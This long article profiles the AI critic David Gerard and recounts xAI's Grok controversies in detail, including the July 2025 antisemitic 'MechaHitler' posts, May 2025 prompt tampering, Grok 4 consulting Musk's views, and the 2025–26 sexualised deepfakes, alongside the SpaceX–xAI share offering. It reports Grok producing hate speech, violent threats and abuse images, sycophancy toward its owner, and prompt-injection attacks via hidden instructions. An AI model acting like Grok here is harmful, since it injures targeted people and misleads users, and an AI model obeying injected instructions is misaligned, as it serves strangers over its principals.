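# David Gerard on Elon Musk, xAI and the Grok controversies

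## Who is David Gerard, and how does he write about AI?

David Gerard (born 1967) is an Australian writer and retired system administrator who lives in London and publishes *Pivot to AI*, a sceptical daily commentary on the artificial intelligence industry. He became known as a critic of cryptocurrency. One of his subjects is Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023 and whose chatbot, Grok, answers users on Musk's social network, X. Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity. In July 2025 Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages. Readers may fairly ask how much a warning about AI is worth from someone whose company releases such a product. Gerard, who has a low opinion of both the warnings and the companies, is useful to read on this question.

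### From bitcoin to chatbots

On his website Gerard lists two books: *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017), about bitcoin and related technologies, and *Libra Shrugged* (2020), about Facebook's attempt to launch a currency. He also runs a cryptocurrency news site that shares the first book's title, and he has blogged about music since 2001. He writes that his old job included tracking new technologies and "advising against the bad ones", and he has done much the same since. Academic reviewers liked the first book. LSE Business Review (2017) called it the first real "no holds barred" attack on the whole cryptocurrency movement. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend work they admire, found it thoroughly researched despite its joke title.

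Gerard's other career is in wikis, and the longest account of it is a hostile essay by tracingwoodgrains, a pseudonymous writer who admits to having strong opinions and not being a disinterested observer. According to the essay, Gerard became a volunteer administrator of Wikipedia in 2004, made more than 200,000 edits and served as a press contact in the UK. He was also system administrator of RationalWiki, a site that debunks and ridicules pseudoscience. Tracingwoodgrains accuses him of using Wikipedia's rules on sources against groups he disliked. Gerard gave up his post as a Wikipedia administrator in July 2025, after other editors opened a recall petition.

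From 2010 to 2014 Gerard was a regular on LessWrong, the forum Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, where much of the modern argument about dangerous AI took shape. He posted more than three thousand comments there, most of them civil, before he came to find the place repellent. tracingwoodgrains reads everything since as bitterness toward a community he once belonged to. That may be right, but his years there also mean that Gerard knows the people and doctrines he attacks much better than most critics of AI do.

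David Gerard tried AI as a subject on his crypto site in June 2023, in *Crypto collapse?* (Castor and Gerard, 2023), written with Amy Castor, a journalist who had long covered cryptocurrency with him. In a later video, *CRYPTO INTERRUPT*, Gerard (2025) recalled that crypto slowed almost to a halt in 2024, so the two of them got bored and started a separate AI site, which turned out to be "great fun". In October 2024, the Australian podcaster Stilgherrian (2024) billed him as co-editor of a newsletter in *The 9pm AI Just Doesn’t Work with David Gerard (#NotAllAI)*. In February 2026, Gerard told the technology podcast Better Offline, in *Hater Season* (2026), that he now did *Pivot to AI* for a job because he had been laid off and there was little work for an ageing techie who complains about AI all day.

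### Five minutes every weekday

*Pivot to AI* comes out as text, video and podcast, all with the same content. Stilgherrian's *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard* quotes its slogan, "It can't be that stupid, you must be prompting it wrong", which parodies what AI enthusiasts tell disappointed users. Episodes are short. My Podcast Data's catalogue, *Explore every episode of the podcast Pivot to AI*, lists one of three and a half minutes on the consultancy Deloitte refunding the Australian government for a report written with ChatGPT. Another, with the blurb "Great Depression 2: Depress Harder", covers the financial press discovering the phrase "AI bubble" and runs just under eight minutes.

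Gerard jokes, but he also includes links that let readers check his account. For example, the show notes in My Podcast Data's *Pivot to AI* for an item about OpenAI and erotica link to the posts by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that started the story, a stranger's joke about them, and earlier *Pivot to AI* pieces on the company's finances.

The method works best on false stories. In mid-2023 newspapers reported that an American military drone under AI control had killed its operator in a simulation. Castor and Gerard traced the story through three corrections at Vice and a clarification from the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the talk where it began. A colonel had described a thought experiment as though someone had run it. Their article ends with a correction of its own, about which program a Texas professor had used to accuse students of cheating.

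A mocking piece that lasts a few minutes has less room for the other side's argument. The same article discusses the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence asking governments and others to make extinction from AI as high a priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Castor and Gerard explain who promoted it, who paid the promoters and how the funders are connected to Altman, but not why a computer scientist with no such connections might have signed. Readers also can't judge how often AI fails from daily reports of its failures, although each failure is real and each report links to a source, because nobody is collecting the successes.

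### What a chatbot does with its instructions

Most of what Gerard writes about involves language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text until they can continue or answer text. A language model breaks text into small pieces, turns each piece into a number and calculates from the sequence so far which piece is likely to come next. It then adds a piece and repeats the calculation. The chatbots ChatGPT and Grok run on such models.

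Castor and Gerard called ChatGPT "a stupendously scaled-up autocomplete" with no concept of truth or falsity, which produces its correct answers in the same way as its invented ones. This describes the basic operation reasonably well, but it failed as a guide to how far the technology could go. In a sequel that September, Castor and Gerard (2023) wrote that the technology was "running out of steam", but the models of 2026 can do much that no model could do then. In the 2025 video, Gerard conceded that AI "actually exists, actually does things", and that language models are surprisingly good at translation, although he still thought them unreliable on facts.

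The company that runs a chatbot steers it partly through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. The company can rewrite these instructions in minutes without retraining the model, and the change can affect every conversation at once. But the model receives the instructions as text, in the same stream as the user's question and any web pages or social media posts it has looked up. Gerard told Better Offline that ordinary software keeps the program separate from the data, because mixing them lets an attacker insert commands, whereas chatbots "cannot tell instructions from data". A stranger can hide an order in an email or a calendar entry and hope that the chatbot follows it, which security researchers call prompt injection. Gerard's example was a set of 14 such attacks on the Gemini assistant in Google's home devices, which researchers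 had presented at a security conference.

Gerard called the problem "absolutely unsolvable", but fourteen successful attacks don't show that it is. Developers train models to put the operator's instructions above other text, which helps but doesn't eliminate the vulnerability. Still, his underlying point is sound, and it matters for any chatbot that reads what strangers post.

### The same grift as crypto

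Gerard's main thesis about AI is financial. In their first article on the subject, Castor and Gerard wrote that AI was "the same grift" as crypto, with "frequently the same grifters." Their evidence was a list of crypto investors and companies that had begun to promote AI as their old business dried up.

The sequel supplied a mechanism. Venture capitalists make their money when another company buys the start-ups they have funded, or when those start-ups sell shares to the public. Castor and Gerard wrote that venture capitalists had put more than $40 billion into AI start-ups in the first half of 2023, while their funding of start-ups in general had halved. Many of the AI start-ups did little except pass queries on to OpenAI. Castor and Gerard saw no way out for AI investors "beyond finding a greater fool", whereas crypto investors could at least unload their tokens on the public through an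 exchange.

By 2026 Gerard's view had hardened into the claim that AI is "fundamentally a venture capital scam", and he gave an example on Better Offline. He said the Japanese investor SoftBank gave OpenAI roughly $20 billion in cash for a stake it could book at $41.5 billion. SoftBank's share price then rose. He described the whole boom as this transaction repeated in private companies whose shares have no daily market price. He expected the collapse to cause an international depression.

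It is ordinary for an investor to mark up a private holding if another buyer would pay the new price, so Gerard's charge depends on there being no such buyer. As evidence, he cites the venture capital trade press, which he reads daily and says is full of investors unable to sell their holdings. This is evidence that the market is overpriced, but it falls well short of showing that OpenAI's shares are worthless, which he also asserted.

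Timing is also a problem for his argument, since the depression had not arrived by December 2026. He told the podcast that market forces would have ended the boom by late 2024, but that a scam lasts longer because everyone in it has a reason to keep it going. If so, the boom's survival counts as a sign of the scam, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence against him.

Gerard knows, however, that the thesis does not need AI to be useless. In the 2025 video he said he was pretty sure that nobody in the bubble cared about the technology at all. He said that if investors had thought they could build a boom on ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, there would now be giant ELIZA data centres. On that view, an AI company can have a working product and a fraudulent price. The improvement in models since 2023 therefore refutes much of what he wrote about their abilities but leaves his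 financial argument largely intact.

### "Not impossible"

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who take it seriously worry about systems more capable than any human that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Gerard treats the idea as the creed of a subculture. In *Ineffective altruism*, Gerard (2023) traced it from Yudkowsky and LessWrong into effective altruism, a movement that tries to make charity do as much good as possible. The movement's best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Gerard summarised the belief as saying that a rogue superintelligence is coming soon and will use people as raw material, so the most effective charity is to fund the people who predict this.

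His favourite example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a benevolent future AI tortures simulated copies of those who failed to help create it. Gerard says he wrote most of RationalWiki's article on it. The title of an August 2025 *Pivot to AI* episode, "AI doomsday and AI heaven: live forever in AI God", conveys the tone but not the reasoning.

Gerard is kinder to the believers than his vocabulary suggests. He wrote in the same essay that effective altruism has "a lot of good people" and that Bankman-Fried cheated them as badly as he cheated his customers. In an undated social media post, Gerard guessed that the movement's members probably do more good than would happen without them, though he added that they need to get rid of the "AI cultists". Castor and Gerard also insist that Yudkowsky is not a charlatan and "means every word he says".

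They judge Altman differently. He told the US Senate that his product might endanger the human race, and asked for a licensing system that would suit large providers such as OpenAI. Around the same time, he was threatening to leave Europe over rules he disliked. They suggest that if the danger were real, the sensible response would be to close OpenAI. They regard this kind of doom talk as advertising, and as a distraction from the harm AI businesses do now, especially to workers.

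Only a small part of this concerns whether the danger exists. Castor and Gerard concede that an AI takeover is "not impossible", then say that current technology is "not within a million miles of that". That claim rests on the 2023 view of AI as autocomplete, which has aged badly. The rest explains why people believe in doom or profit from talking about it. They point out that stories of robot revolts go back to the play *Rossum's Universal Robots* (1920) and arguably to *Frankenstein*, but a danger can appear in fiction before it becomes real. Altman's commercial interest is a good reason to distrust him, but not to distrust Yudkowsky, whom they believe to be sincere and who wants the data centres shut.

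### Musk, xAI and Grok

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Mollman (2023) reported that he later soured on it and came to regard it as "effectively controlled" by Microsoft, its largest investor. According to the encyclopedia entry *xAI (company)*, he founded xAI on 9 March 2023 with eleven researchers.

The name Grok covers both xAI's language model and the chatbot built on it. Musk presented it in November 2023, and xAI promoted its attitude, promising "a bit of wit and a rebellious streak", according to *Meet Grok* (Pringle, 2023). This attitude had a political motive, since xAI set out to make AI less "woke", according to *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* (Rumage). *Grok* (Glover) adds that xAI wanted the chatbot to "maximize truth and objectivity" while answering "spicy" questions that other chatbots might decline. It is not obvious that one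 set of instructions can deliver both objectivity and spicy answers.

At first only paying subscribers to X could use Grok. In December 2024 X opened it to everyone, limiting free accounts to ten messages every two hours, according to a report from The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot 'Grok' is Now Free to All X Users*. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has owned both since 2026.

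The purchase gave one owner the model, the live posts it draws on and the network where it posts. Usually, only the person who asked sees an ordinary chatbot's bad answer, but Grok also has an X account, @grok, that replies publicly when users tag it, so by July 2025 other users could see its mistakes too.

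## What happened when Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025?

In June 2025 Grok wrote that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. This was true, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" without the errors. On 21 June he asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, meaning things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Many of the replies were false. Users wrote that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). Others offered Holocaust denial, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*.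 It is not publicly known whether xAI trained Grok on any of these replies.

On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". The new Grok was noticeably more partisan. *No, Grok, No*, by the AI blogger thezvi, collects replies from around that weekend, including one that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 5 July Grok told a user that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood studio leadership, and that critics "substantiate" the charge that this fills films with progressive ideology.

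On Sunday 6 July, xAI added lines to the system prompt it publishes for Grok, including instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as those claims were well substantiated.

### Sixteen hours

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI changed some code that feeds instructions to @grok. The fullest account of what followed is *MechaHitler*, a video by 80,000 Hours, a charity that steers people towards careers in reducing AI risk. Polish users noticed the change first. Grok, which had answered their political questions neutrally and ignored provocation a day earlier, was now swearing about their politicians.

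At about 8 a.m. Pacific time, a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg and a stolen profile picture celebrated the deaths of children in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas. When a user tagged Grok, it called Steinberg a radical leftist and added, about her surname, "every damn time", a phrase antisemites use when someone they dislike has a Jewish name. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok explained it with more stereotypes. One user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem. Grok chose Hitler, and when another user asked why, it recommended camps.

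By then people were competing to see what they could make Grok write. It called itself MechaHitler, after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. It also produced violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator, and suggested how to break into his home. Stancil reported seeing hundreds of such posts. Grok praised Hitler when users baited it and called him a genocidal monster when someone followed up, but users shared the posts that praised him.

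A screenshot is also weak evidence of what a user asked. thezvi warns that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, which may have prompted some of the replies. This can't excuse all of that day's posts, given how many people got similar results.

xAI switched off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, a little over 16 hours after the change, and deleted many of the posts. For a while the account answered in images, until xAI stopped those too. A statement that evening said the company had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Turkey blocked some access to Grok after it insulted President Erdoğan. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over remarks about its politicians, and its digitisation minister said that "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was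 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. The next morning Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X without giving a reason.

That evening, 9 July, Musk presented a new model, Grok 4, on schedule. He called it "the smartest AI in the world", according to *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025).

### xAI's explanation

xAI explained the failure in a series of posts on the night of 11 July, most of which appear in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company apologised and blamed an update to code "upstream" of the @grok bot, meaning code that does its work before the model starts to write. The cause was therefore "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage quoted by Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*. The update had slipped a set of retired instructions into what the model read.

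xAI blamed three of these instructions. One said that Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to "Reflect that in your response". The last told it to reply "just like a human", to keep things engaging and not to repeat information already in the post.

None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, but it is fairly easy to see how they could lead there. Grok's reply is a likely continuation of its instructions and the thread. When the instructions ask for a human-sounding reply in the thread's tone, rather than a neutral, encyclopedic answer, the likely text is whatever the next participant would have written. In a thread full of neo-Nazis, that participant is probably a neo-Nazi. The line about offending people removes one reason to hold back. The line about repetition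 may have made things worse, because a bot that has to match a thread without repeating it must add something new, which in a thread like this will often be nastier. xAI did not go that far, but said that the instructions made Grok put earlier posts in the thread ahead of "responding responsibly" and reinforced any hate speech already there.

Each reply then became part of the thread, so the next person to tag Grok also fed it its earlier replies. 80,000 Hours suggests that Grok also found screenshots of itself praising Hitler when it searched X for current posts. That is plausible, but outsiders don't know how Grok selected the posts it read.

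Gerard has no known comments on the July posts or Grok's other scandals, but his complaint that chatbots mix up instructions and data fits this case well. The trolls did not need to slip in a command, because xAI itself had instructed the model to follow their lead.

### What Musk said, and what the published prompt said

Musk first explained the posts on 9 July, saying that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too "eager to please and be manipulated, essentially". This fits the Hitler question and the posts about Stancil quite well, but it fits less well with the cases in which, according to Engadget, Grok brought up the Nazis without any prompting. It also doesn't explain why this happened that Tuesday, when trolls had been trying to embarrass Grok since its launch. Musk later blamed "a system prompt regression", using a programmer's word for the return of an old fault. This summarises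 xAI's account, which attributes Grok's compliance to something the company did.

The published prompt line about politically incorrect claims is a poor explanation for a chatbot that starts talking like the people around it, because the line requires claims to be well substantiated and doesn't address tone. Most outsiders suspected it at first, though. Simon Willison, a programmer who tests new models on his blog, called it his "best guess" on 10 July in *14 posts tagged “grok”*. xAI had removed the line on the day of the antisemitic posts, which looked like an admission. But the revised prompts quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* still allow politically incorrect claims if there is "empirical evidence" for them. Evidently xAI either did not think the line had caused the posts or wanted it enough to take the risk.

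The dates cast doubt on all three explanations. Grok wrote its reply about Jews in Hollywood on 5 July, two days before the change that xAI blamed and a day before the reported update to the published prompt. Axios quotes Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who noted that Grok had already used "every damn time" hundreds of times, and he blamed the prompts of a few days earlier. The 16-hour fault may therefore explain the worst of 8 July, but something had already gone wrong with Grok before it.

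### Could a few lines of text do this?

Many people who work with language models doubted this explanation. thezvi was "very confident" that adding the politically incorrect line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar, and suspected fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on selected examples. Musk had been talking about retraining Grok for weeks. Researchers have also found that a model fine-tuned to give bad answers in one area, such as insecure computer code, may start giving malicious answers in others. But thezvi was writing before xAI's apology, about the milder published line. The instructions that xAI later blamed are much more likely to do damage, because a model following them copies its surroundings.

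There is some evidence for xAI's version. The Polish replies changed overnight, at the same time as xAI says the code changed. Users reported that the private Grok, which has a separate tab, behaved normally throughout. On 8 July, Grok described MechaHitler as engineered for "maximum based output" ("based" is slang for defiantly unwoke). Four days later, xAI disclosed that the stray text included the words "You are maximally based and truth-seeking AI". "Based" is common enough on X that this could be a coincidence, but Grok seems to have been repeating its instructions.

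The private Grok behaved well, but this proves less than it might because the two versions may not have run on the same model. Futurism cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, in which a person who had worked closely with Grok said the version on X seemed to lack basic controls that developers usually add after the first stage of training. 80,000 Hours thinks there was decent evidence that xAI had quietly put a new reasoning model on X that weekend. xAI has not confirmed either claim.

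xAI says it found the guilty lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system at a time and check whether the fault disappears. This is the right test, but the apology gave no results from it, and outsiders could not repeat it because they lacked the deployed system. Willison noticed that the line about offending people had never appeared in the prompts xAI published.

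Musk soon weakened the claim that the model was not to blame. According to 80,000 Hours, he said a few hours after @grok came back that xAI was giving up on fixing Grok through the system prompt, because after several hours of trying he had found it too hard to get rid of MechaHitler without making Grok woke. If so, the model's training also contributed to the problem.

The stray instructions most likely set off the behaviour in a model with too little training against it. Willison similarly argues that even if the prompt was responsible, the fact that it could push Grok so far suggests xAI takes a looser approach to safety than other companies. The episode is also hard to treat as a pure accident. *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, a forum post by the team behind the 80,000 Hours video, calls the accidental prompt "surprisingly similar to the intended one".

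### The promises of May

xAI had already been through a smaller version of this. On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk has promoted and that a South African court has rejected. In one case, described in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics and got them, followed by a monologue about attacks on white farmers. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It did not say who. In the same month Grok called itself "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, which xAI also put down to the modification.

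Earlier that year, in February, users found that xAI had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees changing them without review and keep a team watching the bot around the clock. None of this prevented the July failure. The stray instructions were missing from the published prompts, and whatever review the code change received did not catch them. Despite the promised monitoring, Grok misbehaved in Polish for hours before anyone at xAI noticed. These lapses are fairly ordinary for a software company in a hurry, but they came only eight weeks after xAI had promised to fix this weakness.

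### Grok 4, Congress and the Pentagon

Grok 4 had its own scandal within two days. Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and watched it search X for Musk's posts on the subject. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), others saw it do the same when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango. When asked whom "one" should support, Grok looked at a range of sources and set out the arguments.

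Nothing in the system prompt told Grok 4 to consult Musk. Willison guessed that the model inferred it should use Musk's opinions as a guide because xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. xAI largely agreed on 15 July, saying that when asked what it thought, Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for the company's. Similarly, when asked for its surname, which it doesn't have, it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's events and answered "MechaHitler". xAI added a line telling Grok to rely on "independent analysis" and said it was working on a fix to the model itself.

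On 21 July members of Congress from both parties wrote to Musk about the antisemitic posts. The U.S. Senate letter (2025) said Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. The members asked what tests xAI runs before it updates Grok, whether any cover antisemitism or incitement against Jews, and what checks the company had added after May. They also asked whether anyone had seen warning signs before the updates of 14 May and 4 July and, if so, why xAI had released the updates. The questions were good, but 4 July was the wrong date. xAI had already traced the fault to a change on 7 July, so it could have answered truthfully about 4 July without mentioning that change.

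The letter asked for answers by 11 August. That month xAI published a report on Grok 4. Outside evaluators, including the British government, had helped test the model. According to 80,000 Hours, the tests showed that without safeguards it might help someone make a biological weapon. This was useful work, but testing a new model for dangerous knowledge would not catch bad instructions added late on a Monday night. xAI had also released Grok 4 a month before the report, about a week after it finished training the model.

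xAI did not lose its government business over the scandal. About a week after the posts, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including xAI. 80,000 Hours, which calls the July episode a "warning shot", says that officials first planned to leave xAI out and that the company's allies in the Trump administration intervened. The Defense Department conceded that Grok's outputs were "questionable", but said much the same of every AI system it used.

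### Flattery and sexualised images

In November 2025 Grok's replies on X began to flatter Musk extravagantly, nine months after it had told users that he deserved the death penalty. The flattery was embarrassing but did little harm. A more harmful problem emerged in late 2025 and early 2026, when users found that they could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress that person. Some of the photographs were of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

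Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. It can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X said at the time that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The images also renewed questions about the Pentagon contract. In Landers's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* (2026), the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn said that an enemy might exploit Grok's faults once the military was running it on classified servers.

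Regulators have been slow. In October, Ofcom (2026) published an update on the Grok investigation along with its review of how X handles reports of hate and terror content. Ofcom found improvements at X but remained concerned, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission has its own investigation. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced the Digital Services Act, its existing law on large platforms.

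Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and its subsidiaries, including xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, on 23 November 2026. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), Virginia alleges that Musk led a decision to use sexual content to win users for a lagging product, and that the company removed standard safeguards to do it. The company denies that it tolerates such images. In a statement quoted in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), it blames people who broke the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and says it promptly tightened the protections.

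Musk had also blamed manipulative users in July 2025, until his company found the fault in its own code. The states' allegation is more serious than anything xAI admitted then, because it concerns a feature that the company advertised as "spicy mode" and chose to keep. On 1 December New Mexico filed a similar suit that names Musk personally as a defendant and alleges that staff warnings were ignored, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

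## What does Gerard say about Musk's AI business?

Gerard has followed Musk's deals more closely than Musk's chatbot. When xAI bought X in March 2025, his headline called the result "the new AOL Time Warner", after a 2000 merger that became a well-known example of corporate folly. On 2 February 2026 he covered Musk's plan to merge SpaceX with xAI and then take the merged company public. An item on 20 March covered the huge share offerings that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. On 28 May Castor and Gerard published "The SpaceX IPO works like a crypto fraud, but with AI". An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. The listings at My Podcast Data give the titles, jokes and sources for these items but not the arguments, so it is easier to test the charge of fraud than to say exactly how Castor and Gerard support it.

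### Musk on both sides of the deal

SpaceX bought xAI in a share swap. The Decoder (2026) reported that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX had few credible competitors in rockets, and its satellite internet business, Starlink, was growing. Bloomberg reported in *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) that xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other companies.

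Musk controlled both companies, so no outside buyer had to agree that xAI was worth $250 billion. This fits Gerard's complaint about the paper values of private AI companies. In a comment that wasn't about Musk, he told Better Offline that same week that the trouble starts when such a company goes public and people think "wait, this sucks".

SpaceX's offering was therefore a fair test of his view, and the initial price counted against it. SpaceX split each share into five in May, which put the merger price at about $105 per new share. The public paid $135, which made the $250 billion in shares that xAI's owners had received worth about $320 billion. This doesn't prove that xAI deserved its valuation, since investors couldn't buy into the rocket and satellite businesses without also buying into xAI.

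### Who buys and who sells

In a crypto "rug pull", promoters talk up a token they hold, the public buys it, the promoters sell and the price collapses. In a small example Gerard gave Better Offline, a scammer created a token around an AI coding project, and the project's developer promoted it and made $300,000 while the token fell to zero. The tagline of the May item, "Elon rugpulls your pension", applies the term to SpaceX.

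Once SpaceX was listed on Nasdaq, xAI's backers held shares they could eventually sell there, which gave them the exit that Castor and Gerard had said AI investors lacked. The comparison is sound to that extent.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 555,555,555 shares at an expected $135 each, about $75 billion in all. Tech Policy Press' *Contemplating 'Muskism' and the Age of Trillionaires* (2026) put the company's expected value at $1.77 trillion, so the public was buying about 4 per cent of it. Musk kept 82.4 per cent of the votes, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each. SpaceX reserved up to 5 per cent of the offering for employees and people its executives chose. Braverman (2026), in a hostile blog post, *It was the age of foolishness*, wrote that retail investors (people buying for themselves) got 30 per cent of the shares instead of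 the usual 10.

Many pension schemes invest in index funds, which hold whatever is in an index such as the S&P 500, without judging whether each share is a good buy. When a company joins an index, the funds that track it have to buy its shares at the market price. Index providers usually make a new company wait first, which gives that price some time to settle.

Castor and Gerard list four outside sources for the May item: SpaceX's filing and three about shortening this wait. Nasdaq and FTSE Russell had introduced faster entry for very large offerings, and S&P was considering it. If Castor and Gerard worry that pension savers would have to buy before the excitement wore off, that is reasonable.

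The amount index funds must buy is also easy to exaggerate. S&P decided against a fast track into the S&P 500, according to The Information's *SpaceX Forecasted to Burn $350B by 2030* (2026), so funds that follow that index did not have to buy SpaceX shares at once. Many indexes also count only the shares available for trading, which limits what a fund must spend on a company that has sold 4 per cent of its shares. Patterson, speaking at an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *SpaceX Goes Public + What IPOs Tell Us About Capital Markets*, complained that some commentators were misrepresenting this issue. Patterson sits on the board of Vanguard, which runs index funds, but was speaking personally.

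"Fraud" is harder to defend. In a rug pull the insiders sell, but here SpaceX issued the shares and the money went to the company, not to Musk. Insiders may sell later, and the comparison would be stronger if they sold in bulk. Buyers also got part of a real business, with revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $2.58 billion, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. Fraud also requires deception, and SpaceX disclosed more than most crypto promoters do. It told investors that Musk would control shareholder votes, that it owed $29.1 billion, and that some of its plans relied on "technologies that do not exist".

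The criticism of SpaceX's price is stronger. The $1.77 trillion valuation was about 95 times the previous year's revenue. The economist Paul Krugman made his own comparison with bitcoin. In *Hype and Glory*, he conceded that Starlink makes a profit, but thought only incredible growth there could justify the valuation. Tully (2026), in *Top analyst has harsh words for SpaceX debut*, reported that the analyst David Trainer told investors to avoid the offering. SpaceX answered that it had identified a potential market of $28.5 trillion, nearly the annual output of the United States, with $26.5 trillion of it in AI. The size of that market is weak evidence of how much of it SpaceX will get.

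The shares began trading on 12 June. They surged and then cooled, according to S&P Global's *SpaceX Funding Priorities Post-IPO* (2026), but nothing resembling a rug pull had happened by late June. SpaceX's first earnings report as a public company, covered in The Information's *SpaceX’s $7.8B Q2 Revenue, AMD Stock Falls Despite 50% Revenue Growth* (2026), showed quarterly revenue of $7.8 billion, compared with an average of about $4.7 billion a quarter in 2025.

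Small shareholders probably face more risk from Musk's spending than from him selling shares. Goldman Sachs's models project that SpaceX will burn through $350 billion by 2030, more than four times what the offering raised, and the other shareholders cannot outvote him.

### Data centres in space

Musk justified the merger mainly by AI's demand for electricity. He proposes to meet it by putting data centres in orbit, where solar panels produce more power. In February he said space would be the cheapest place to run AI in 36 months, "but probably closer to 30", according to Fortune (2026). Deutsche Bank expected orbital data centres to approach the cost of ground-based ones only well into the 2030s, according to CNN's *Elon Musk's bold new plan to put AI in orbit* (2026). David Bader, a data scientist CNN interviewed, guessed three to five years.

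Gerard discussed the plan that month with Stilgherrian, whose show notes describe a "suitably cynical look" at the AI bubble and link to SpaceX's announcement that it would "make a sentient sun to understand the Universe". The notes don't include Gerard's objections. His closest published remark is from July, in The Tech Report's *The rising cost of AI is reaching tipping point* (2026), where he was discussing data centres in general and said that "forward-looking statements are when a CEO can just make stuff up".

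SpaceX's prospectus partly supports Gerard. The company wants to send 100 gigawatts of computing into orbit every year, but warned investors that the timeline "may be difficult or impossible to determine". Musk had been much more definite on the podcast. Still, SpaceX already operates about 9,600 satellites and launches its own rockets, so it has a better chance than anyone else. The technology analyst Ben Thompson takes roughly this position. In *xAI*, he found no financial model that justified the offering but considered data centres in space plausible.

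Gerard is less reliable on data centre construction. He told The Tech Report that even a one-megawatt site takes two years to build, and that companies promising gigawatt sites had switched on "maybe a few tens of megawatts, if that". xAI is a counterexample. It rents about 325,000 Nvidia processors to Anthropic alone, which would draw more than 300 megawatts even at one kilowatt each, including cooling.

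### The Memphis turbines

xAI built quickly partly by supplying its own power. It opened its first large data centre, Colossus, in 2024 in a disused factory in south-west Memphis, near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had plenty of industrial pollution. The grid could not deliver enough electricity in time, so xAI brought in gas turbines. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, photographed 35 of them from the air. xAI had applied for permits for 15 and did not yet have any.

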